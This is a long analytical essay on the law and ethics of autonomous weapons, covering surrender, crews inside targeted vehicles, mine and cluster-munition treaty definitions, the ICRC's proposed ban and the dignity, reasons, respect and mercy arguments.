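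How much this helps the case for autonomous weapons depends on how well they must recognise surrender. Sparrow distinguishes three possible standards: as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Someone who cares only about reducing deaths should accept the first. Someone who thinks each surrendering soldier has a right to a proper effort should insist on at least the second, because using a machine does not reduce what an army owes that soldier.

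Even the lowest standard requires a measurement, but there are no published figures for how often soldiers or machines misread surrender in combat. The Gaza case shows that people fail, but not that a weapon would have failed less often.

A remotely operated drone is also an alternative to a frightened soldier or an autonomous weapon. Its operator, watching by video, is in no physical danger and can still wonder why a man is waving a cloth. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that other unmanned systems share the advantage of having no life to protect. But the enemy can jam the operator's link, and the operator can't react within a fraction of a second. Avoiding these problems gives an autonomous weapon real military advantages, but it isn't evidence that the weapon would be better at sparing people.

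### Whether anyone may bind the decision beforehand

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti (2016), in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare*, object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons make no mistakes. They borrow from administrative law the idea that an official who has been given discretion may not commit in advance to a fixed answer and then refuse to look at the individual case. For example, a housing officer with the power to make exceptions has to be willing to consider one.

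Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that armies exercise a similar power over individuals, with far graver consequences. The law of war permits but never requires an attack on a lawful target, so somebody always has a choice. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon has made that choice for people he knows nothing about, and the weapon cannot reconsider it. Article 36 also objects to using algorithms to bind decisions in advance, and stresses that attackers may spare even someone who fits the description of a valid target.

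One reply is that the analogy is overstated. A housing officer has to consider an exception because the applicant may be entitled to one, but an enemy soldier who is still fighting has no accepted right to have his attacker consider sparing him, unless the ICRC was correct about capture. The other reply is that administrative law itself lets officials adopt general policies as long as they remain open to exceptions. A weapon supervised by someone who can stop each strike might meet that condition, but one that works alone for hours could not.

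If the argument succeeds, it is hard to limit to weapons aimed at people. Soldiers inside an air-defence radar or a tank will also die because of a decision a commander made before knowing they were there. Nobody will consider their case either, and their lives are worth as much as those of soldiers in a trench. The duty Lieblich and Benvenisti describe would therefore permit automatic fire at an incoming missile but condemn many strikes on crewed objects, including uses of the Harpy that armies already accept.

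The duty exists because the decision affects someone's life, and it affects the radar operator's life whatever the commander was aiming at. A defender of the usual line between people and objects could object that the commander aimed at the radar and only foresaw the deaths. That distinction matters in some moral theories, but it makes little difference to this duty. The argument distinguishes occupied targets from unoccupied ones, rather than people from objects.

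### What armies have done

The ICRC's paper of August 2026 still discusses anti-personnel autonomous weapons as something armies might develop, and its legal analysis says that present practice is to use autonomous weapons against objects. This is not quite accurate, because anti-personnel mines are autonomous weapons by the ICRC's own definition. Most of the evidence on more sophisticated weapons comes from three conflicts.

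In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported on fighting in 2020, when forces loyal to the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. The panel said that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish munition with rotors, had hunted down and attacked convoys and retreating soldiers. It said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. Many newspapers reported this as the first time a machine had killed people on its own.

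The report describes what the Kargu-2 could do, but it doesn't confirm that the weapon attacked anyone in that mode or identify anyone it killed. STM, the manufacturer, said that an operator has to choose the target. An attack on Haftar's troops would not have been unlawful just because they were retreating. Its legality would depend on whether any of them had surrendered or were too badly wounded to fight, and the panel's brief account doesn't include that information.

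Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza, profiled people but had no weapon. According to an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. The clues included belonging to a messaging group with a known militant and changing phones often. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers said they sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

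The officers also said that a check of a sample had found the system right about 90% of the time. They said it sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked in error. Even the correct matches would only have shown a link to an armed group, not a continuous combat role in it.

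The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. In both accounts, people approved the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, and a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not have covered it. But human approval does not fix a poor category, especially if the reviewer has twenty seconds to decide. Article 36 had already drawn the same lesson about human approval from American "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men because their behaviour fitted a pattern.

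In Ukraine, jamming has given both armies a strong reason to automate. Many attack drones now carry software that takes over for the last few hundred metres, after a pilot has picked the target. Because a person chose the target, these are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. But if a soldier tries to surrender after the link is lost, nobody may be able to call the drone off. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had also attacked by themselves on a small scale. It said they could recognise 64 kinds of Russian military object, meaning equipment such as vehicles, not soldiers on foot. Outsiders have not been able to verify the claim.

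The evidence about surrender is better. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. The crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, which led him to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said it had taken a position in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots, and that the Russian soldiers there had surrendered to the machines.

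These cases weaken the objection that nobody can surrender to a machine because it can't take prisoners, since a drone can evidently escort a man to people who can. They also show that a camera may pick up enough detail to recognise surrender. But in both cases human operators watched the pictures, worked out what the soldiers meant and decided not to attack. The Ukrainian army also has much more reason to publicise successful surrenders than to release footage of the ones its crews missed.

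## People inside objects and objects that stand in for people

Any rule that separates attacks on objects from attacks on people has to classify attacks on people inside objects and on people found through objects. Many of the objects that the ICRC calls military by nature carry people. A soldier in a field can raise his hands to a drone, but a soldier inside a tank is out of sight, and a weapon that searches for tanks does not detect him. In other cases the object is only a way of finding someone, as when an army looks for an enemy officer's phone in order to kill him.

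### Crews

While a tank's crew is fighting, the tank and crew are both lawful targets, so an attacker doesn't have to consider the people inside separately. That changes when someone inside is wounded or surrenders.

Suppose a blast has knocked a tank's loader unconscious while the gunner keeps firing. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids making the loader the object of an attack, but the tank remains a lawful target, and whoever fires at it is trying to stop its gun. Lawyers disagree about whether the attacker has to weigh the loader's life, because the proportionality rule mentions only civilians. The ICRC argued in its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention that wounded soldiers should count too, since the law gives them special protection. The US Defense Department holds in its law of war manual that wounded soldiers on a battlefield have accepted the risk of being near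 military targets, though it still asks for feasible precautions to protect them.

Both views permit the shot while the gunner is still firing. They differ if the whole crew is unconscious and the tank is lying in a ditch. On the ICRC's view, the attacker must weigh the crew's lives against the advantage of destroying a tank that the enemy might tow away overnight. On the American view, he need only consider whether he can feasibly spare them, perhaps by waiting until medics have taken them out. A munition that homes in on tanks neither weighs the crew's lives nor considers whether they can be spared.

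If a tank's crew turn the turret to the rear and climb out with their hands up, nobody may attack them. Their enemy may capture the tank, or blow it up once they have moved away. But if the engine is still running, a heat-seeking munition could strike the tank while the crew are standing on the hull.

At sea, surrender protects the vessel too. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of lawyers, exempts surrendered enemy vessels from attack, along with lifeboats and rafts. A warship is one of the ICRC's standard examples of a target with a stable status, yet it can stop being a lawful target as soon as its captain surrenders. The German submarine U-570 surrendered in August 1941 after a British Hudson aircraft attacked it south of Iceland. The submarine's crew waved something white, the Hudson stopped firing, and aircraft circled overhead until ships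 arrived. A weapon that recognised submarines by their outline would not have detected the surrender, because the outline stayed the same.

Aircraft are an easier case. Article 42 of the Protocol protects anyone who parachutes from an aircraft in distress, except paratroopers. A person under a parachute doesn't look or move like a fighter jet, so a profile for jets wouldn't match them, even if nobody had planned for that.

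An attacker can't always escape his duties to people by naming an object as his target. In March 1944 another German submarine, U-852, sank the Greek steamer Peleus in the South Atlantic. Its commander, Heinz Eck, had his men fire for hours at the rafts and wreckage, which had survivors among them. He told a British military court in Hamburg that he had wanted to destroy the debris so that no aircraft would find it. The court rejected his defence that he was aiming at objects and convicted him, and a firing squad shot him. The case doesn't mean that attackers must spare every tank with a wounded man inside, because a tank is different from a raft full of survivors.

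A target profile for tanks or ships therefore doesn't cover the crew, so the attacker has to judge before launch whether crew members are likely to be wounded or surrendering. This is fairly easy for a column of tanks moving up to attack, since few of the crew will be either. It is much harder after the first hits. If a commander releases six munitions over four tanks, two may attack vehicles that are already burning, with survivors crawling out. To protect the crew, the commander could release no more munitions than there are tanks, and engineers could try to make the sensor reject a vehicle that is on fire or has its hatches open.

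### Canning's bow, arrow and archer

In 2006 John Canning, in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, proposed that armed robots should attack weapons and leave people to human operators. Canning was chief engineer of a division at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, and part of his concern was cost. Armed unmanned systems needed an operator to approve each use of force, so that they didn't kill someone by accident, which made it expensive to use them in large numbers. He wanted to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". A robot would find and destroy the enemy's weapons by itself. If a commander wanted to kill a particular person, an operator would take over by remote control. Canning returned to the idea in a 2009 article, *You've Just Been Disarmed. Have a Nice Day!*

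He compared the enemy's weapons to a bow and arrow and the enemy soldier to an archer. In his view, the US military already had weapons that automatically attacked bows or arrows. The Phalanx and the Patriot shot down missiles. A version of the Tomahawk missile used radar to search for ships, and CAPTOR, a naval mine in service from 1979, detected submarines by sound and released a torpedo at them. People might die in such attacks, but only "as a secondary consequence of going after the weapon".

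The ships and submarines are weak precedents for Canning's proposal. He wanted robots to warn an enemy that they were about to destroy his weapon, so that he could abandon it and live. A submarine's crew can't simply abandon it, and CAPTOR gave them no warning. Its torpedo could drown a hundred people as a secondary consequence of hitting the submarine. These weapons show that a navy was willing to attack crewed vessels automatically, but not that targeting a weapon spares the people using it.

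Canning also cites landmines. Most countries had given up anti-personnel mines, while anti-tank mines caused much less controversy, and he took this as support for not targeting the archer. But he also says that the essential problem with anti-personnel mines is that they stay lethal for decades, which is a reason to limit how long any mine works, including anti-tank mines.

Canning didn't think the law required his restriction. He quotes Major R. Craig Burton, of the US military's law school for army lawyers, who said that an attacker could often target either the person holding a gun or the gun itself, and "legally there's no difference". Canning wanted to overcome political objections as well as legal ones. But Burton's remark doesn't help him in one respect, because if there's no legal difference, an attacker can't avoid the rules that protect the person by saying he aimed at the gun.

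### The soldier holding the rifle

Suppose one of Canning's robots detects a rifle held by a soldier 300 metres away. The rifle is about 90 centimetres long and, for most of its length, less than 10 centimetres deep. At that distance, an aiming error of a thirtieth of a degree moves the shot by 17 centimetres, so the robot could easily miss the rifle and hit the soldier. If he is holding the rifle across his chest, even a perfect shot may go through it and hit him.

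If the soldier is fighting, this is lawful. But the robot's criteria would also match a wounded man slumped over his rifle, or one walking towards the enemy holding his rifle above his head in both hands. In a town they would match policemen, guards and herdsmen. Brehm's point that having a firearm doesn't make someone a valid target holds whether the engineers write "rifle" or "person with rifle" in the specification.

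The proposal has one advantage over a profile based on the human body. Most soldiers who surrender put down their weapons, and a robot that looks only for rifles in use would no longer identify them as targets. A warning would also help, because the robot would then only have to detect whether a man had left his rifle on the ground, rather than work out what he intends. Canning wanted the robots to carry loudspeakers and non-lethal weapons, such as a beam that heats the skin painfully, to persuade people to move away.

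Warning a soldier to let go of his weapon takes time, which he may use to shoot. An army might accept losing some robots to spare people, but a small munition diving at its target can't wait for a response. A warning also does nothing for a soldier who can't hear it, doesn't understand the language, or is too badly hurt to let go. Canning's own plans for protecting the robots include an instruction to "kill the source" of incoming fire. Unless the robot can hit a rifle without hitting the man behind it, the division between targeting machines and targeting men would fail once someone shot at the robot.

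Canning's idea works best when people can get away from the weapon, as when a mortar crew has run to a ditch and left the mortar behind. It depends on whether the attacker can destroy the object without killing anyone. The attacker usually can't do this when the object is a rifle in someone's hands, so calling the rifle the target makes very little difference to the person holding it.

### What it means to represent a person

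In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC proposed a paragraph, 35 bis, that would ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ban would cover weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". The first phrase comes almost word for word from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The second covers weapons that recognise people by other means, and it is the only part that might apply to an object standing in for a person.

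How much it covers depends on the word "represents", which the paper doesn't define. On a narrow reading, a profile represents a person if it describes a human body, for example by its outline, its heat or the way it walks. On a broad reading, it represents a person if the user chose it in order to find one. An attack triggered by any phone connected to a fighters' radio network would escape the narrow reading and fall under the broad one. (A missile that a commander sends after one known phone is not autonomous in the first place.)

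The ICRC's separate proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature would also rule out the attacks on phones and on the fighters' pickup truck. It would not rule out Canning's robot, because a soldier's rifle is a weapon, and enemy weapons are the first item on the ICRC's list of objects that are military by nature.

| What triggers the weapon | Ban on persons, narrow reading | Ban on persons, broad reading | Limit to objects military by nature |
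|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of a walking person | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Any phone on a fighters' network | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Pickup truck of a kind fighters use | Allowed | Probably prohibited | Prohibited |
| Army rifle in a soldier's hands | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Tank with its crew | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The example of the rifle therefore decides which reading the ban needs. Under the narrow one, a manufacturer could sell a weapon that targeted infantry by detecting their rifles or helmets and describe it as a weapon against equipment.

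The broad reading needs a limit, because an army that destroys a tank is often glad to kill the crew too. One possible test is whether the strike would still be worth making if nobody were there. An empty tank is usually worth destroying, but a phone on a table isn't, nor is a single rifle on the ground when the enemy has hundreds of thousands. Strikes on the motorcycles that Russian soldiers have ridden in attacks in Ukraine would plausibly count as targeting people under this test. The motorcycles are army vehicles, but they cost little, and the point of hitting one is to stop the rider.

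Such a test would fit the purpose of the ban, but it depends on the attacker's reasons, which an inspector can't determine by examining the weapon. A stricter drafter could add a list to paragraph 35 bis and prohibit profiles based on anything that people wear or carry. That would cover the rifle, the helmet and the phone without asking about motives. It would not settle the case of the motorcycle, and it would prevent Canning's robot from destroying rifles even where it could do so safely.

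The mine treaty's definition depends on what a mine's designers intended, whereas the proposal's paragraph 35 bis covers weapons "designed or used" so that people trigger them. A commander could therefore break the rule with a weapon meant for vehicles if he used it in a way that made people set it off. The ICRC leaves open whether he must want this to happen or only that he should expect it. The second interpretation would protect people better, and given the long argument about vehicle mines, drafters should probably settle the point in advance.

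### The definition of an anti-personnel mine

Mines are rudimentary autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. States have tried to separate anti-personnel mines from anti-vehicle mines since the 1990s, so mine law is the longest test of the distinction between targeting people and targeting objects.

In 1996 the members of the CCW defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. Campaigners feared that a government could keep a mine that worked against both people and vehicles by saying that people were only its secondary target. A year later, the negotiators of the Mine Ban Convention dropped the word "primarily". Article 2 defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and that will incapacitate, injure or kill people. The convention completely bans these mines but does not ban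 mines designed to be exploded by vehicles.

The negotiators then made an exception. An anti-tank mine takes little skill to remove once found, so armies fit some with anti-handling devices, which set the mine off if an enemy soldier tries to lift or disarm it. Although a person triggers the explosion in that case, the convention doesn't class an anti-vehicle mine as an anti-personnel mine merely because it has such a device.

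The exception applies only if the device is part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it, and activates when someone tries to tamper with the mine "or otherwise intentionally disturb" it. The United States wanted the treaty to allow systems that scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together, in which the small mines keep soldiers away from the large ones. The other negotiators refused, and the United States never joined the treaty.

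The word "intentionally" was supposed to protect people who disturb a mine by accident. But a device under a mine detects only movement, so it can't distinguish an army engineer from a curious child or a farmer whose plough has caught on the mine. The drafters made the device's legality depend on a person's intention, which sensors also have trouble detecting in a surrendering soldier.

Ordinary fuses cause a similar dispute. Some vehicle mines have a tripwire or a tilt rod, a thin upright rod that sets off the mine when pushed over. A person walking through tall grass may push the rod over, just as a tank would. The ICRC, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and a number of governments hold that a mine a person can set off by accident is an anti-personnel mine, whatever its maker calls it. Britain and some other governments have maintained that the convention doesn't cover vehicle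 mines at all. Negotiations in Geneva on separate rules for vehicle mines ended in 2006 without agreement.

Even with a simple pressure fuse, the maker's threshold doesn't settle whether a person can set off an anti-vehicle mine. A typical mine of this kind goes off under about 150 kilograms, roughly twice the weight of an adult. But a runner's foot can strike the ground with two to three times the runner's body weight, which for someone who weighs 70 kilograms is equivalent to between 140 and 210 kilograms. Whether the mine explodes also depends on the shape of its pressure plate and how deep it is buried.

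The campaigners' reading fits the treaty's purpose better. It is also easier to check, because a technician can put a weight on a fuse or pull a tripwire, but nobody can measure a designer's intention. The objection is that the drafters chose the word "designed" and specifically exempted some mines that a person's touch sets off. The campaigners can reply that the exemption covers only deliberate tampering, which would have been odd to specify if accidental contact didn't matter.

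Newer sensors make it easier to design a mine for one kind of target. Russia has used two such mines in Ukraine. The POM-3 is an anti-personnel mine with a seismic sensor that detects approaching footsteps. The PTKM-1R detects the sound of vehicles and launches a warhead that attacks them from above. The convention would ban the first and permit the second, although both respond to vibrations in the ground. Russia hasn't joined the convention, so it doesn't make either mine illegal for Russia.

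### Casualties and withdrawals

Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,279 people in 2024, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). Improvised mines, which armed groups make themselves, caused 2,077 of these casualties. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused another 1,540, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011.

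Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that total casualties rose to at least 6,929 in 2025, including 5,078 civilians. Improvised mines were again the deadliest type, with 1,530 casualties, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). That was about a quarter fewer than the year before, so other devices must have caused the overall increase. One reason for the increase was that refugees were returning to Syria, where casualties rose by more than half.

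The campaign's main findings for 2024 contain no separate figure for vehicle mines. Subtracting the two known types leaves 2,662 casualties, but these include victims of unexploded shells and unidentified devices, so the numbers don't show how many people the permitted mines hurt. Even a low figure wouldn't prove that vehicle mines were safer without data on how many mines of each type were in the ground and how many people passed over them.

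The permitted mines also kill civilians. In November 2010, an anti-tank mine in Cambodia's Battambang province killed fourteen people who were riding home from farm work. The mine went off when a vehicle drove over it, as its designers intended, but the war it was laid for had ended more than a decade earlier. A ban on mines that people trigger would not have saved them, but they would have survived if the mine had been built to switch itself off after a few months.

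Improvised mines show another weakness of a definition based on design. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025) counts an improvised device as an anti-personnel mine if the presence, proximity or contact of a person is meant to set it off. But Arab News notes that a person or a vehicle may detonate these devices, and there is usually no drawing or specification to show which the maker intended. If someone buries a pressure plate in a road to stop army trucks and a child sets it off, the only practical way to classify it is by what it does.

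The treaty's definition has been much more useful for eliminating stockpiles. Ninety-four member states have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines, and 157 of the 162 current members say they have none in stock, according to Human Rights Watch. Officials could do this because an anti-personnel mine is a physical object they can recognise, count and blow up. Much of the evidence comes from governments' own reports, since the treaty has no permanent inspectorate. But clearing land is harder to fake than a report, and 32 countries have also cleared all the anti-personnel mines they knew of from their land.

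Autonomous weapons with cameras would be harder to count than mines. A drone that recognises tanks might use the same airframe, sensor and warhead as one that recognises people, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update. Paragraph 35 bis also mentions only developing and using such weapons. The mine treaty bans producing, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines as well, and those bans made the inventories possible.

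Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began to withdraw from the mine treaty in 2025, and the last withdrawals took effect in 2026. They cited the "security situation in our region", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

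Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a country at war doesn't take effect until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would suspend the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch considers this unlawful and says that Ukraine has since made and used anti-personnel mines, including types that drones deliver.

These governments left because they wanted mines against infantry as well as the anti-vehicle mines the treaty had always allowed, not because the definition was too vague. Armies have long had a reason to want both, since soldiers on foot can find anti-tank mines at night, lift them and open a lane for their vehicles, unless smaller mines make it too dangerous. An enemy who faces weapons that attack only vehicles can also send his men forward on foot. A rule that exempts people gives armies a reason to adapt, and it most disadvantages a defender who expects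 an attack on foot. States that agreed to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons would probably come under the same pressure.

### Munitions that each look for one vehicle

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans bombs and shells that scatter small explosives, called submunitions, over an area, but it exempts weapons that meet five conditions. The weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms and be "designed to detect and engage a single target object". Each must also have an electronic mechanism to destroy itself and a feature to deactivate it if the mechanism fails.

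The German SMArt 155 artillery shell falls within the exemption. It releases two submunitions, which descend by parachute while scanning the ground with infrared and radar sensors. When a submunition detects a vehicle that fits its target profile, it fires a metal slug through the vehicle's roof. The shell is an autonomous weapon because the submunition finds the vehicle itself, within an area the gunner chose. Germany has supplied the shell to Ukraine.

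The ICRC uses the exemption as a precedent for treating people and objects differently. It cites legal commentators who think the word "object" points to weapons against vehicles and equipment. The four-kilogram minimum weight supports this reading, because that is far more than is needed to kill one person. The drafters also allowed weapons that select their own vehicles only in small numbers, and only if they stop being dangerous soon afterwards. The American CBU-105 bomb releases forty warheads that each search for a vehicle, and the convention bans it because that is too many.

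The convention's definition also doesn't require the object to be military. A submunition that hit a bus could meet all five conditions, although the ordinary rules of attack still protect the bus. When the target is a tank, the slug goes through the thin roof armour into the crew compartment. A technician can count and weigh the submunitions and test the sensors and the self-destruct mechanism before the shell leaves the factory, but none of those checks covers whether the people inside the target will still be fighting when the shell arrives.

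## Whether the moral stakes follow the same line

When a munition fires a slug through the roof of a tank, the crew die because a sensor reading matched a profile. If a weapon picked out a soldier in a trench, the soldier would die for the same reason. The ICRC considers weapons aimed at people the graver moral problem, but it expresses some doubt about crews in a footnote to its 2021 paper. The footnote quotes a 2020 report in which the ICRC and SIPRI wrote that similar concerns could apply to "inhabited military targets" such as aircraft, vehicles and buildings. It also quotes a 2018 report in which the ICRC suggested that these concerns could limit even weapons aimed at equipment, depending on the danger to human life.

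Four moral arguments dominate the debate. Each combines a premise about how one person may kill another with a claim about autonomous weapons.

| Argument | Moral premise | Claim about the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Nobody may kill a person without treating him as an individual | It kills whoever fits a general description |
| Reasons | Whoever decides to kill should act for morally relevant reasons | It decides, but cannot act for reasons |
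| Respect | Enemies must still treat each other as fellow human beings | Its use breaks that relationship or shows contempt |
| Mercy | Someone should be free to decline a lawful shot when the moment comes | Nobody has that choice after launch |

All four arguments imply that killing someone with an autonomous weapon is wrong even if the law permits the attack and the weapon makes no mistake. They give no reason to object to shooting down an anti-ship missile, because nobody is on board. But their premises concern the person who dies, regardless of what the weapon was set to target, so they seem at first to apply to the radar's operators and the tank's crew as much as to the soldier in the trench. Anyone who draws the moral line between people and objects has to show that being killed as the target is worse than being killed inside a targeted object.

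### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, raised the dignity objection at the United Nations in 2013 as its expert on unlawful killings. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) argues that a soldier keeps his right to dignity even when an enemy may lawfully kill him. Dignity requires others to treat him as a separate and irreplaceable person. But whoever programs or activates an autonomous weapon decides to kill people "in advance, in the abstract", without knowing the circumstances in which each of them will die.

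Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty. If a legislature orders death for everyone who commits a certain crime, the judge can't consider the defendant's individual circumstances, and human rights bodies object to that even when the defendant is guilty. The comparison is strained, because a court already has the prisoner in its power and has plenty of time to decide. Soldiers rarely consider an enemy's personal circumstances before shooting at him.

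In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the German political scientists Rosert and Sauer urge campaigners to put dignity first. Campaigners had mostly argued that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer point out that better technology could defeat this argument. They also object that it implies killing soldiers with autonomous weapons is fine as long as civilians are safe. In their view, a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon is a "data point" just as a civilian would be.

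Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues instead from a duty not to delegate to a machine the authority to begin using lethal force, because a human must determine each time that killing is legally and morally legitimate. He is also concerned about fixed gun turrets and sentries, which armies use for defence.

The main criticism is that none of this applies only to autonomous weapons. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, made this point in a personal contribution to an ICRC blog in 2018. Pop argued that if dignity rests on people's capacity to make their own choices, as many opponents of the weapons assume, then every weapon that kills violates it. Pop also considered the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's view that dignity is a high rank that all human beings share. On that view, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult, but then dying of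 a virus would be one too.

Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, argued in 2016 that people under attack have little reason to care whether the bomber above them has a pilot. Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, accepted in 2018 that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several senses. But she says other weapons do too, and advises opponents to use several kinds of argument rather than rely on the one about dignity.

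Rosert and Sauer reply that vagueness doesn't disqualify an idea, since the law of war also relies on vague ideas such as proportionality. They add that the manner of killing matters to the person who dies, and even more to a society in which no soldier carries the burden of having killed. The first point is fair, but it doesn't answer Pop's question about what makes these weapons different. Heyns would answer that nobody considered the person who died. That is also true of much artillery fire, but a gunner at least believes that the enemy is in a certain trench now, so the two weapons do differ in degree.

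The dignity argument gives even less reason to distinguish targeting people from targeting objects. A profile that looks for soldiers records something about each one, such as his heat or outline, while a profile that looks for radars records nothing about the operator. If being a data point is degrading, it is hard to see why being missing from the data would be less so. Heyns says that treating people as objects is "even more clearly the case" with incidental casualties. On his account, a family living beside a targeted tank would have a stronger complaint than a soldier the weapon was built to find.

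*Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* takes a similar approach based on Kant. It acknowledges that autonomous weapons may also attack targets such as state infrastructure, but is mainly about lethal attacks on humans. An attack on a power station with workers inside would belong to both categories.

Heyns is concerned with whether humans keep meaningful control, and he doesn't draw his own line between people and objects. He imagines a weapon that enters a building, identifies one enemy commander and kills only him, sparing the civilians whom a bomb would have killed. Heyns thinks this might be acceptable, because a person chose the target and the weapon strikes soon afterwards in a confined space. For the same reason, it is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. He would still consider a ban if armies were likely to misuse such weapons elsewhere.

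### Reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser consider a sociopath who joins the army and follows every rule of war, but to whom moral considerations mean nothing. Most people would object to sending him into battle if an ordinary soldier were available, even if both would shoot the same people. Purves and his colleagues argue that an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath because it can't pick its targets for the right reasons, even if it picks the right ones.

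The argument depends on regarding the weapon as the one that decides, since a rifle has no reasons either and nobody objects to rifles on that ground. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) suggests that the people who design, program and deploy a weapon could do the moral reflection. This is a good answer for a gun that fires at incoming missiles for ten minutes while an officer watches. It is weaker for a weapon that searches a district for hours and chooses among targets its makers did not foresee, because their reasons may not fit the situation it encounters.

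When applied to the test cases, the argument separates crewed targets from uncrewed ones. If the sociopath were ordered to destroy radars, he would be as indifferent to their operators as to men in a trench.

Heyns distinguishes weapons, which exist to inflict deadly force, from self-driving cars, which may kill pedestrians but are designed to avoid doing so. Someone could use this distinction to defend the line between people and objects, arguing that a munition built to destroy radars is more like the car because killing isn't its purpose. But a munition that dives on a radar without waiting for the operators to leave isn't designed with comparable care to spare them.

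### Respect and the public's sense of it

The respect argument goes back to Thomas Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972). Nagel held that whatever one person intentionally does to another, even in war, must be aimed at him as a person and express an attitude towards him. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow asks whether someone who uses an autonomous weapon can meet this condition.

If the weapon is an agent that chooses whom to kill, there is no relationship between two people. But Sparrow thinks many such weapons are better understood as tools. In that case the relationship is between the officer who launches the weapon and the people it kills, even though she, like an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates, doesn't know who they will be.

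Sparrow therefore turns to what using the weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. Convention partly determines which acts show contempt. Sparrow takes the widespread revulsion at autonomous weapons as evidence that most people see using them as contemptuous, and he thinks this shared understanding helps make it disrespectful. He admits that relying on convention makes the argument weaker than critics of the weapons would like.

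Of the four arguments, only this one could easily separate people from objects, because a convention can treat them differently without a deeper reason. The CAPTOR mine attacks crewed submarines automatically, yet it has caused little outrage. If most people think it contemptuous to send a machine after soldiers but not after a submarine, then respect may require that distinction. But then the argument only describes where people already draw the line. It is not a reason to draw it there, and it would support a different line if their feelings changed.

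In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020) argue that soldiers on opposing sides have something like a contract. Each gives up his right not to be killed, but only to other human combatants, who can understand the value of a life. A soldier can't transfer his permission to kill to a machine, so a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon breaks the contract.

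Nobody has signed this contract, so its terms are open to dispute. A sceptic could say that soldiers have faced mines for more than a century and that anyone enlisting today knows about weapons that find their own targets. Even on the terms Skerker and his colleagues propose, the contract makes no exception for vehicles. A tank driver has given up the same right as an infantryman, and to the same people. An exception allowing machine attacks on tanks would need the further claim that crews accept such attacks when they climb aboard, but conscripts seldom choose where they serve.

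Public opinion matters a good deal to Sparrow's version. Rosert and Sauer cite polls in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. They also cite a global poll in which 61% were opposed. These polls can't show whether people object more to attacks on soldiers than to attacks on missiles or tanks. Finding out would take an experiment in which researchers described the same strike to randomly chosen groups and changed only the target.

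In 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz published two survey experiments in the United States that varied other circumstances. Respondents were much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect American forces, and more willing to develop them when they feared that others were doing so. The results suggest that the revulsion Sparrow relies on depends on the situation, but they concern the weapons' purpose rather than their targets.

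### Mercy

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer collects stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and didn't shoot. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, saw a man run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell saw him as a fellow creature and not a fascist, and let him go. Walzer doesn't claim that the rules of war protect such men, who are still lawful targets.

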